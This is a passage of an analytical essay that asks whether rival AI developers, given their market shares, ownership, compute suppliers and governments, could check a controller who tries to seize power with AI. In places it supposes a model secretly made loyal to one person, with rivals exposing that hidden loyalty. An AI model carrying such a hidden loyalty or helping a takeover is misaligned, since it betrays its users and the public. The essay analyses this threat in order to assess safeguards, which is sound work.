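The nine developers in the table would have an effective number of 9 if they were all the same size. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count roughly four companies at the frontier, which gives an HHI of 2,500 if their shares are equal. Actual shares are unequal, so the effective numbers are much lower.

*The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of consumer AI services at about 60%. The HHI would be 3,600 if countless tiny companies shared the other 40%, and 5,200 if one company had all of it. The effective number of developers, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI, is therefore between about 1.9 and 2.8, however the other 40% is divided.

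Revenue might be more evenly split. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by March 2026, and Anthropic was closing the gap, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite. In a hypothetical split where OpenAI and Anthropic each had 40% and four others had 5% each, the HHI would be 3,300 and the effective number about 3. The real figure is hard to work out because Google and Meta build some of their AI into search and social media instead of selling it separately.

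Epoch's June table includes estimates of how much computation went into training some of the models. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about eight times as much as OpenAI's GPT-5 and about fifty times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Counting only the latest model with an estimate from each developer, xAI accounts for 79% of the combined total for xAI, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

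| What one counts | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine developers, treated as equal | 1,111 | 9 |
| Four frontier companies, treated as equal | 2,500 | 4 |
| Revenue, invented split | 3,300 | 3 |
| Consumer AI services, early 2026 | 3,600 to 5,200 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Computation used in training, seven developers | About 6,400 | 1.6 |

The last row is too rough to rely on because Epoch labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, the models come from different years, and Google and Meta are missing. Treating computation as power is also risky, because xAI, which developed Grok 4, had the lowest score of the nine developers in June.

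Total computing capacity would be a better guide to what a developer could do in an emergency, but much of it is rented. Suppose five developers each use a fifth of the capacity, and three of them rent from the same cloud company while the other two own their data centres. The effective number is 5 if capacity is counted by user, but 2.3 if it is counted by owner, because the cloud company then has 60% and the other two owners have 20% each. The second figure is more relevant if the cloud company or its government is the controller.

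### Is the industry concentrated?

Economists and lawyers disagree about how many developers are close enough to matter, though less about the present than about the future. When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra called the competition fierce, but they expected the large fixed costs of computing power, data and talent to push the market towards concentration. They feared that this would bring "unprecedented accumulation of power" if AI came to do most work.

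Corrigan (2025) was more pessimistic in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He thought the industry was likely to become less competitive because large technology companies control computing power, data, access to models, and the products through which customers get AI. A developer with a good model could still fail if it had to rent its chips from one competitor and reach its customers through another.

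Goldstein and Salib disagree. They point out that a frontier model is expensive to train, but an equally good one is cheap to train six months later. DeepSeek said it trained V3 for just over $5 million, while GPT-4, a weaker model, had cost over $100 million. They expect developers to keep catching up cheaply because the cost of reaching a given level keeps falling, and because a small improvement at the frontier requires a huge increase in computation. They also doubt that having more users gives a company a lasting advantage, since developers now improve models mainly by training them on hard problems whose answers a computer can check.

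Goldstein and Salib limit their claim to the market for models and agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. Corrigan includes those markets, so both claims could be right. They disagree over whether controlling chips or cloud computing will let a company shut out rivals that could otherwise build good models cheaply.

A developer six months behind the leader is a serious competitor on price, because many customers will accept a slightly older model that costs much less. But it may not restrain the person who controls the leader. If he needs only a three-month lead, developers six months behind are no check on him, however many there are.

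### Why an index of market power can miss political danger

Officials use the HHI to help predict whether companies will be able to raise prices. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which companies can't raise prices but are still "immensely powerful". In their 2045 scenario, four AI companies have automated about 6% of the world economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year at a profit margin of about 1%. An antitrust lawyer might find little to object to, yet any of the four might be able to stop much of a country's work by switching off its AI systems.

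The HHI can even fall as power becomes more concentrated. If the leader stopped selling its best models and kept them to itself, it would lose customers and market share. The HHI would then fall, making the market look more competitive just as one company gained exclusive access to the most dangerous tools.

The index also doesn't distinguish the controller from his rivals. Suppose the largest company in the market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% belongs to the controller. Its three rivals have 50, 33 and 17% of what is left, so their effective number is 2.6. That number doesn't reflect that he has more resources than any one of them. If he is a head of government who buys from all four companies, he may have no market share.

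Concentration still matters politically. Frazier argues that when there are only a few companies, officials and executives can more easily protect each other's interests at the public's expense. A president can call four chief executives into a room more easily than forty. But this can happen even when the HHI is low, because the only companies that matter to the president might be the three with security clearances.

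The most useful measure depends on the task. For refusal and exposure, it is a plain count of capable developers, since a company with 10% of the market can publish evidence as easily as one with 40%, even though it adds only a sixteenth as much to the HHI. For keeping others supplied or helping them resist, an effective number based on spare computing capacity would be more informative than one based on sales.

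## Test who owns and controls each rival

Counting developers, by number or by size, treats each one as a separate decision-maker, but one investor may own parts of several. A share in a company can carry a claim on its profits, a vote on who runs it, or both. An investor who only profits from a company doesn't want anyone to ruin it, but one who controls its board can order it to keep quiet. Google's stake in Anthropic, worth well over $100 billion, is a silent stake, which earns profit but carries no vote.

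### Who profits from Anthropic and who runs it

To list its shares in November 2026, Anthropic had to disclose who owned them. An amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission put Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable. The final prospectus put them at 14.6% and 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Those percentages leave out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that the banks had bought them all, which cuts each stake by a further 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

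Amazon had lent Anthropic money through notes that convert into shares. Full conversion would have given it 23.8% of the company, but it chose to keep a cap on its ownership instead.

Neither company can vote on general matters, because both hold Class N shares, which Anthropic reserves mainly for business partners. But a Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

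Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They also jointly hold a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the general vote. That vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. Existing trustees choose new ones.

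Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how its Class F share votes (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders can't reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share has no fixed end date, but if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without payment (International Business Times Australia, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

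Amazon and Google therefore cannot use their votes to silence Anthropic. It is less clear who could restrain the founders. The trust can remove the directors it elected but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The agreement that governs the trust isn't public. In early October one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, as loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. These rules matter most if the chief executive is the one who controls Anthropic, since they determine whether anyone inside the company can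 stop him.

Shareholders without votes can have other kinds of influence. In its filing, Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as at once investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Cloud marketplaces run by such partners brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue. Google has also promised up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to conditions, and several shareholders sell Anthropic computing capacity. Zinner cautions that such contract rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined an earlier version of Google's partnership in 2024 and decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Google's holding and commitments have grown a great deal since.

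### Investors with stakes in several developers

OpenAI's owners overlap with Anthropic's. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company and held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft said in October 2025 that it owned about 27% of the company, but later funding rounds have diluted that stake. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026), OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. At the $852 billion valuation of the completed round, Amazon's money would buy about 6% of OpenAI and Nvidia's about 3.5%.

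OpenAI raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. SoftBank took part again, as did MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company (CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*).

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia therefore have money in both leading developers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Both bought more shares when Anthropic listed. Nvidia also invested in xAI. It sells chips to all three developers, so some of what it invests returns as sales. Some investors worry that these deals inflate the companies' valuations.

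Some rivals also share investors. Sequoia and Coatue helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a website relaying a TechCrunch report. Both funds joined OpenAI's November round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 was different because it changed who controls xAI's shares as well as who profits from them. The Saudi company Humain had invested $3 billion in xAI and expected to receive SpaceX shares in exchange for its stake. The purchase did not reduce the number of frontier developers, because SpaceX wasn't one. But it gave xAI a parent with a large rocket and satellite business, and with government customers that a public accusation might upset.

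### Measuring a link between two rivals

In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified HHI that adds points for each pair of companies an owner connects.

Suppose companies A and B each have 25% of a market. Without any link they contribute 25² + 25² = 1,250 points to the HHI. The next step is to work out how much the people who control A care about B's profits, compared with A's own. If A owns a silent 13.7% of B, each dollar B earns is worth 13.7 cents to A, so the weight is 0.137. The people who control B own nothing of A, so their weight on A's profits is zero. The last step is to add the two weights and multiply the sum by both market shares:

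Points added = (A's weight on B + B's weight on A) × A's share × B's share

For the silent stake this gives 0.137 × 25 × 25, or about 86 points. The table compares it with a merger and with a case in which A has complete control of B but receives only 13.7% of its profit. The market shares are invented.

| Link | A's weight on B | B's weight on A | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent 13.7% stake | 0.137 | 0 | 86 |
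| Full merger | 1 | 1 | 1,250 |
| Full control, 13.7% of profit | 0.137 | 7.3 | About 4,650 |

In the bottom row, control with a small share of the profit adds nearly four times as much as a merger, because A bears little of any loss it imposes on B. A loses only 13.7 cents when B loses a dollar, but keeps the whole of any dollar it earns itself. If A controls B, it will therefore sacrifice up to $7.30 of B's profit to earn one more dollar, since 1 ÷ 0.137 is about 7.3. After a merger, A would bear all of B's loss and would have no reason to do this.

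Google's final stake of 13.4% would add 84 points in the same example, just under the US agencies' 100-point line for mergers.

The modified HHI, like the ordinary one, is meant to predict prices, but control matters in political abuse for the same reason. An owner with votes can dismiss a chief executive who was about to go to the newspapers, or forbid the staff to test a rival's model, while an owner with just a claim on profits can only complain or sell. If anything, the index understates the danger of control, because it assumes that owners want profit, and someone trying to take over a country might be willing to ruin a company he controls to do it.

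### The dispute over airline shareholders

A shared investor might still undermine the check if silent or minority stakes made rivals challenge each other less. Airlines are the best-known test of this, because a few large fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, hold shares in most of the big American carriers.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, calculated the extra concentration from shared ownership on each US airline route from 2001 to 2014 and compared it with ticket prices. The extra concentration was about ten times the increase that US agencies then presumed harmful in a merger. They estimated that prices on the average route were 3 to 7% higher than if the airlines had had separate owners. Something else might have raised both prices and shared ownership, so they also looked at BlackRock's purchase of Barclays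 Global Investors in 2009, which changed who held airline shares for reasons that had little to do with airlines. They again found higher prices where shared ownership rose more.

The size of those extra points depends on an assumption about control. When a company has several owners, the modified index averages their interests according to how much control each has:

A's weight on B = (c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + …) ÷ (c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …)

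Here c is an owner's share of control over A, a is its share of A's profit, and b is its share of B's profit. Suppose a fund owns 10% of both companies, with votes to match, and each company's founder owns the other 90%. The weight is 0.01 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.012, and if each company has 25% of the market, the link adds about 15 points to the index. If millions of tiny shareholders held the founders' shares instead, each one's control multiplied by its profit share would be practically zero, so the weight would be 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 1. The index would then be the same as if the companies had merged, even though the fund owns only a tenth of each.

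Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the airline result in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found that the link between shared ownership and ticket prices came from the market shares in the formula, not from the parts that measure ownership and control. In the example above, if A's market share rises from 25 to 35% while B's stays at 25%, the same silent 13.7% stake adds 120 points instead of 86, even though ownership hasn't changed. Anything that changes both market shares and prices on a route, such as a competitor leaving, can therefore make shared ownership appear to raise prices.

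Azar and his co-authors rejected the criticism, and economists still disagree about it. Even in the original estimate, shared ownership by funds with votes raised ticket prices by only a few per cent. Amazon has no general vote at Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board. If Amazon's control over each company is set at zero, its stakes in both add nothing to the modified HHI between them. The airline evidence is therefore a poor reason to exclude OpenAI or Anthropic from the count for sharing investors.

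### Would Google expose Anthropic?

A direct stake in a rival differs from a shared investor because the owner is itself one of the companies that might have to speak up. Suppose engineers at Google found a hidden loyalty in Claude and Google published the evidence. For every $100 of profit Anthropic lost as a result, Google would lose $13.40 through its stake. Google would gain $6.60 overall if $20 of that profit moved to its Gemini models, but lose $3.40 if only $10 did.

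In general, a company profits from exposing a rival's misconduct if it captures a larger share of the rival's lost profit than the share of the rival it owns. A company with no stake in the rival gains from any customer who switches to it. This comparison leaves out lawsuits, retaliation and conscience, any of which could matter more than the money.

Alphabet and Amazon have large stakes in Anthropic but could bear a steep fall in their value. Asianet Newsable put Google's stake at $125 billion to $140 billion before the listing, or 3.6 to 4% of Alphabet's market value. If a scandal halved Anthropic's value, Alphabet would lose about 2% of its own, and Amazon would lose about 2.5%. Amazon also has more reason than Alphabet to stay quiet about a scandal, because it sells Claude to its cloud customers and has no similarly strong model to offer them.

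A shareholder might also prefer a private warning to a public one, since a private warning could protect the investment. It would work well if a rogue engineer had planted the loyalty, but if the chief executive had ordered it, the warning would prompt him to hide the evidence.

Google's stake itself does little to discourage Anthropic from criticizing Google. It gives Anthropic's founders no share of Google's profits, and it gives Google no vote it could use to silence them. If Anthropic found something wrong with Gemini, the pressure to say nothing would come from the risk of losing financing and sales.

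### A rule for passing or failing

Two developers fail the ownership test if the same person, company or group can appoint or remove the people who run both, or can veto a decision by either to refuse a customer or publish evidence. They then count as one, because one decision can silence both. If the common owner is the controller himself, neither counts. Developers that share only silent investors pass. A pair also passes if one holds a silent stake in the other, but the estimated chance that the holder would expose that rival should be lower, perhaps 20% instead of the 30% in the earlier illustration.

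The table applies the rule to the five American developers.

| Developer | Main owners | Who chooses its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, the founders, other investors | The founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia, other investors | OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of Alphabet's votes |
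| Meta | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk |

No name appears twice in the last column, so all five pass and the count stays at five. The drawback is that a handful of founders have great power over their own companies. At Meta, a plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control led to a lawsuit in Delaware in autumn 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

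In China, Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, which makes models that compete with its own. Later investors have probably diluted the stake. If it still lets Alibaba block important decisions at Moonshot, the two companies count as one developer. If it carries only ordinary minority votes, they count as two, though Alibaba would have more to lose from exposing Moonshot than Google would from exposing Anthropic.

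A developer that passes this test now could fail it later. Once Anthropic's founders' share lapses, nobody could automatically outvote a buyer of Amazon's or Google's stake. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has planned for this by giving directors staggered three-year terms from then on, so a hostile buyer could not replace every director at once. The trust would also keep its right to elect a majority of the board.

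Two developers that merge fail this test immediately. With the invented probabilities used earlier, going from five developers to four lowers the chance that at least one exposes an abuse from 83% to 76%. It also raises the chance that all of them refuse a president from 33% to 41%, but that gain disappears if the merged company's head is more willing to supply the president than the two previous heads were.

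## Test who can cut off each rival's computing power

Amazon and Google cannot vote to silence Anthropic, but they rent it computers that run Claude. A developer without computing power cannot train models or serve customers, so a supplier might disable it without owning any of its shares. The test is to find out who could cut off each developer's computing power, how quickly they could do it, and how long the developer would need to replace it.

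Suppose a supplier must give three months' notice before cutting off a developer, and a new supplier needs a year to deliver. The developer would be short of computing power for nine months, long enough for someone to carry out a six-month plot. If a new supplier could deliver in two months, the developer could switch before the notice ran out, and the old supplier would have little power over it.

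A developer's engineers could probably test a rival's model for a hidden loyalty and publish the results using a small fraction of the developer's chips. Serving every newspaper and court that the controller had cut off would take far more. A developer can therefore pass this test for exposing a hidden loyalty but fail it for keeping others supplied.

### The Colossus lease

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX. SpaceX's subsidiary xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, had built it to power its own Grok models. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs* gives its size as over 222,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic had been so short of capacity that it was rationing Claude at busy hours. It used the new supply to double the five-hour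 usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying customers.

Elon Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year. He now wrote that he had spent time with its senior staff and that SpaceX had already moved its own training to the larger Colossus 2. SpaceX may also have had a technical reason for renting out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

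Musk also said that SpaceX would supply computing power to AI companies that took the right steps for humanity, but that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if their AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic.

Two weeks later SpaceX had to describe the contract in the filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The deal now included part of Colossus 2. The following week Musk called it a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had wanted the short term. He promised "a reasonable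 off-ramp" but warned that SpaceX might need the computers back if capacity became very tight, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The two descriptions are consistent, because three fixed months plus 90 days' notice come to about six months.

The ordinary notice clause gives Musk more power than his remark about harming humanity does. The passage of the filing that Willison quotes puts no conditions on the right to terminate, so either side could end the agreement without accusing the other of anything. It doesn't show whether SpaceX could also cut Anthropic off immediately by alleging harm.

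The companies enlarged the deal several times, and by the time Anthropic published its own prospectus in October, it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX into 2029. Spending would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so the earliest SpaceX could lawfully withdraw the computers is about April to June 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

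In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated online, suggesting that Anthropic would leave in mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. On 18 November he said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has not announced such an order.

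The lease may also have left the industry with one fewer competitor. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called it a blow to the idea that Grok would remain a frontier model. If he is right, the lease strengthened Anthropic as a possible check on power but weakened Grok as one.

### How long a replacement would take

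Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more computing power than it has, and linked its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If replacing lost capacity took as long, a developer cut off with 90 days' notice would face a gap of 9 to 15 months.

The gap could be much shorter if someone had idle computers. Colossus 1 was due to come online for Anthropic within a month of the announcement because xAI had already built it. Anthropic can also buy computing power on short contracts, and it took delivery of $5.0 billion worth in the third quarter of 2026 at significantly higher prices. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX's largest customer also accounted for about $5.0 billion that quarter, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. If this is the same $5.0 billion, SpaceX was Anthropic's emergency supplier,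 and it is unclear who could have replaced it.

At full delivery, SpaceX would bill Anthropic $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. That total will grow as other suppliers deliver, and short contracts cost more per chip. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's capacity will therefore be smaller than these sums suggest, though losing it would still be hard.

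By 10 November Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The table shows the main deals in the October prospectus, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. TPUs and Trainium are AI chips designed by Google and Amazon, respectively.

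| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
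| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a breach or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly: either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure its facility lease in time; otherwise only after a breach or late delivery |
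| AMD | AMD | Probably over $20 billion | Not stated | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

Long contracts protect Anthropic less than they seem to, because many of the terms oblige it to pay but don't guarantee that a supplier will always deliver. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

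The list also has fewer independent suppliers than rows, because Google designs the TPUs that Broadcom leases to Anthropic. Including a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPUs planned for 2028 to 2031, Google's chips make up about half the value of all the deals. Some of the smaller suppliers have yet to secure money or buildings. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on such conditions or carry rights to terminate, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and nearly all of that falls due after September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, much of the capacity that might replace it would still only be planned.

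### When one AI company stops serving another

AI companies also sell each other access to models, and they sometimes withdraw it. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because SpaceX had acquired Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. "Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX" proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, 76 days after the announcement.

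Cursor could still offer its users other companies' models, so it would lose a product but stay in business. A developer that loses its computers has to move its training, customers and stored data, which is much harder.

xAI gave its own customers even less time. The night before the Colossus announcement, it told them that it would shut down eight models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, on 15 May. One customer complained that it had only just spent time and money moving to that model. A newspaper or court that relied on a single developer's AI to investigate a controller could lose it as abruptly, for commercial reasons that had nothing to do with him.

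### Four developers on three clouds

A small invented industry shows how to find the weak points. Arbor, Brook, Crane and Dune develop AI, and the cloud companies Halden, Iver and Juno rent them computers. Arbor and Brook can run only on Halden, Crane can run on either Halden or Iver, and Dune can run only on Juno.

```
Halden ---- Arbor
Halden ---- Brook
Halden ---- Crane ---- Iver
Juno ------ Dune
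```

The table shows who keeps running when clouds refuse service.

| Clouds that refuse | Developers still running |
|---|---|
| Halden | Crane, Dune |
| Iver | Arbor, Brook, Crane, Dune |
| Juno | Arbor, Brook, Crane |
| Halden and Iver | Dune |
| Halden and Juno | Crane |
| Iver and Juno | Arbor, Brook, Crane |

No single cloud's refusal would leave only one developer running, but refusals by Halden and either of the other two clouds would. If each developer has a 30% chance of exposing an abuse, as in the earlier illustration, a controller who persuades both clouds to refuse cuts the chance of exposure from 76% to 30%.

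The table assumes that Iver has enough capacity for all of Crane's work. If Crane needs both clouds, Halden's refusal stops Arbor, Brook and Crane, and only Dune is left. The smallest set then shrinks from two clouds to one. Crane is also worse off than if it had used a single cloud, because either supplier can now stop it. Using several suppliers protects a developer only if the others have enough spare capacity when one cuts it off, and in 2026 capacity was scarce.

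A controller who owns Halden wouldn't have to persuade anyone. The same search can include owners and governments as well as clouds.

### Suppliers depend on their customers too

SpaceX would lose a large share of its revenue if it cut Anthropic off. The customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. According to *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*, a German financial article, Evercore ISI analyst Kutgun Maral calculated that the full payments would equal 25 to 28% of SpaceX's forecast revenue for early 2027.

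In August Musk briefly renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, under a contract for $920 million a month, and might look elsewhere if SpaceX treated Anthropic badly.

This is a good reason to expect SpaceX to keep serving Anthropic in ordinary times. It is a weaker one if Musk is the controller, since a man about to take over a country might accept losing a quarter of his company's revenue. The loss might also be brief, because SpaceX could use the computers for Grok or rent them to someone else, as 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. SpaceX has described the ability to reassign capacity to its own AI as an advantage of the contract.

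Contracts restrain suppliers in a similar way. If Amazon or Google broke its long-term agreement with Anthropic to silence the company, it would probably owe Anthropic a great deal of money. But a court might take months to award the money, and whoever controlled the supplier would have little to fear if they expected to control the courts too. SpaceX could end its agreement without breaking it, by giving notice and waiting.

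Anthropic's best protection is software that divides its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which took years and considerable investment to build. A supplier of one kind of chip therefore can't shut Claude down alone, although it can slow Anthropic's training or force it to turn customers away. Anthropic also plans to lease more of its chips in dedicated data centres, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it.

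A supplier's power can also work in the public's favour. A company head who rents his computers is easier to restrain than one who owns them, because his suppliers can cut him off even though he has his own models. If Anthropic's chief executive were the controller, Musk's threat to reclaim Colossus would be a check on him. But Musk would be a poor judge of when to carry it out, since he owns a competitor and would gain from Anthropic's fall.

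### A rule for passing or failing

A developer fails the cut-off test for a given abuse if the controller can stop enough of its computing supply to keep it from doing its task, and the developer can't find a replacement in time. Two developers count as one if a single supplier could do this to both.

If Musk were the controller, Anthropic would still have enough computing power to expose what he was doing, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would still supply it. It probably wouldn't have enough to keep serving large numbers of other people, at least until its newer contracts delivered. If OpenAI's chief executive were the controller, Anthropic's lease with SpaceX would be little risk unless he could persuade Musk to help him. OpenAI also rents from Microsoft and Amazon, so those two companies together could weaken both leading developers. Google and xAI are harder to cut off because their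 parent companies own large data centres.

Nearly all of these developers still share a chipmaker or a foundry, a factory that makes chips other companies design. Nvidia designs the chips in Colossus and most of the rented clouds, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes advanced chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. An earthquake, a blockade or a refusal by TSMC would therefore affect companies that seem to have different suppliers, and adding more developers that buy the same chips would not help. The effect would be slow because chips already in data centres would keep running for years. Rivals could still expose an abuse, but they could not expand to match a controller who had already stockpiled chips. Chinese developers that use chips made in China are a partial exception.

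## Test which governments can command the rivals

Suppose the head of an American arms manufacturer tried to take over the United States with AI that he had secretly made loyal to himself. The five American frontier developers could act as five separate checks on him, since none of them answers to him. If the president tried the same thing, the five might amount to only one check, because a single federal order could silence them all. Governments can legally compel companies in ways that other companies cannot, such as by requiring export licences, issuing secrecy orders or taking over a company outright.

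A government can command a developer if it can give it orders, license its models or chips, buy from it on a large scale, or punish it. Usually this is the government of the parent company's country, though a few developers answer to two governments. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California, so Britain could regulate it too. Britain would then have a way to silence it, but the London staff would also have somewhere to speak from if the threat came from Washington.

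Developers in the same country can count separately when the controller is a company head. But if the controller is a government, the developers it can command together count as one at most, and as none if it can rely on them to obey.

### How many states are close enough

Epoch AI's June scores show how many countries had a developer close to the leader. The table groups the nine developers by country for each cut-off.

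| Longest lag allowed | American developers | Chinese developers | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 months | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 months | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 months | 5 | 4 | 2 |

xAI and DeepSeek were at least ten months behind, and the last row assumes they were less than twelve. The first row probably holds for other months too. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been at least four months behind since 2023, so a three-month cut-off would have left only one state at any time since then.

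None of the nine developers is European. The usual candidate is Mistral, a French company that Nolan (2026) mentioned in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* as a possible answer to the threat to Europe's independence in AI. Mistral would add a third state only if its lag fell within the cut-off.

By this count, foreign rivals are a stronger check on Beijing than on Washington. In June, four American developers were ahead of the best Chinese model, so a Chinese leader who used AI to tighten his rule would face foreign rivals that were not behind. An American president who did the same would face foreign rivals about seven months behind.

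### Washington's hold on its developers

The US government gained influence over the country's AI developers in 2026, partly through formal orders such as National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June. Fudan University, relaying an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, links one of the memorandum's clauses to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The White House apparently wants vendors to have less freedom to interrupt, degrade or modify a model during national security missions. As a result, OpenAI's insistence on running its models in the cloud, where it could switch them off, may protect it less than it seemed to in February.

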